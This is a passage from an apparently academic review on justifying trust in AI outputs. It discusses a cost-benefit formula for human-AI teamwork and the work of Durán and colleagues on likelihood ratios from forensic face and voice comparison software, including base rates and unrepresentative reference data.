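Here Δ is the reduction in loss compared with the better of the two members alone, c is the cost of working together, and λ is the smallest reduction in loss that an institution demands per unit of cost. In the example with weighted errors, Δ is 149 − 85 = 64. If teamwork takes 20 extra hours, the net gain is 24 when λ is 2 and −16 when λ is 4, so teamwork is worthwhile only in the first case. The paper suggests that high-risk institutions such as hospitals may set λ higher because they assign a high cost to interaction. That is reasonable only if the loss already gives grave errors their full weight, because otherwise a busy hospital could use the formula to justify dropping checks that save lives.

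The paper also answers Alvarado's worry about unexplained errors by including monitoring and escalation among the social indicators, so that people can anticipate and detect failures. This should work for common failures, but a clinic that handles 5,000 cases a year would wait 20 years, on average, to see an error that occurs once in 100,000 cases. It would have to pool its records with those of many other clinics to learn about such errors from monitoring.

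### Faces and voices in court

Forensic science provides a real case similar to Humphreys's example of the wrong suspect. In *From understanding to justifying* (2024), Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, who include forensic scientists from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, apply computational reliabilism to software that compares faces and voices. They conclude that people can be justified in believing the software's output, though this output does not name a person.

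The software scores how similar two images or recordings are. Experts then collect pairs of images taken under conditions like those of the case, some of the same person and some of different people, and look at how often each kind of pair scores about as high as the images in the case. Suppose 5% of same-person pairs and 0.01% of different-person pairs do. The likelihood ratio is then 5 / 0.01 = 500, which means the score is 500 times as probable if the images show the same person as if they show different people.

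The ratio is not the probability that the suspect is the man in the video. If the suspect and 1,000 other men were equally likely to be him before the comparison, a ratio of 500 raises the suspect's probability to only about 33%. Even a perfectly calibrated system may give a ratio of 500 or more to as many as one in 500 pairs of different people. A high ratio for an innocent man is therefore not necessarily a system error, but someone may later make a grave mistake by treating it as an identification.

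The ratio itself can also be badly wrong. If the video is dark and the experts used well-lit images, they may not have noticed that dark images of different people look more alike. Suppose 0.5% of dark different-person pairs reach the same score, while 5% of same-person pairs still do. The correct ratio is then 10, and the experts have overstated the strength of the evidence by a factor of fifty. Durán and colleagues therefore think representative data may be even more important than general performance measures. They also recommend repeating the comparison on different samples of the case data, where there are enough. This protects against bad luck better than rerunning a network on the same two photographs, because a match that depends on a chance feature of one video frame will probably disappear in the next.

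The scientific indicator for face and voice recognition is that faces and voices are known to identify people. The criminality classifier has no comparable indicator. Even so, this indicator only weakly supports a particular match, because people's ability to recognise a friend across a table does not show that a program can recognise a stranger in a blurred video.

Durán and colleagues expect expert witnesses to rely mostly on technical and scientific indicators, and judges or juries to rely more on social ones, such as peer review, professional standards and the expert's certification. They acknowledge that some indicators may be unavailable, for instance when a company keeps its training process secret. A few of the remaining indicators could then have too much influence, a danger they call the "tyranny of the few". They note that if the European right to a fair trial turned out to require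 explainable methods, their argument would be void, however reliable the software was.

Dividing the labour between experts and judges carries its own risk, because the social indicators mostly concern the method in general. Biedermann's *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy* separates a method's reliability from the accuracy of a single report. A certified expert using a peer-reviewed system can still have chosen the wrong comparison images for this case, and the certificate would not reveal the mistake. Durán and colleagues think that other forensic experts can best raise such objections. An accused person with access to such an expert can contest the output as Smart and colleagues want, by asking how dark the comparison images were.
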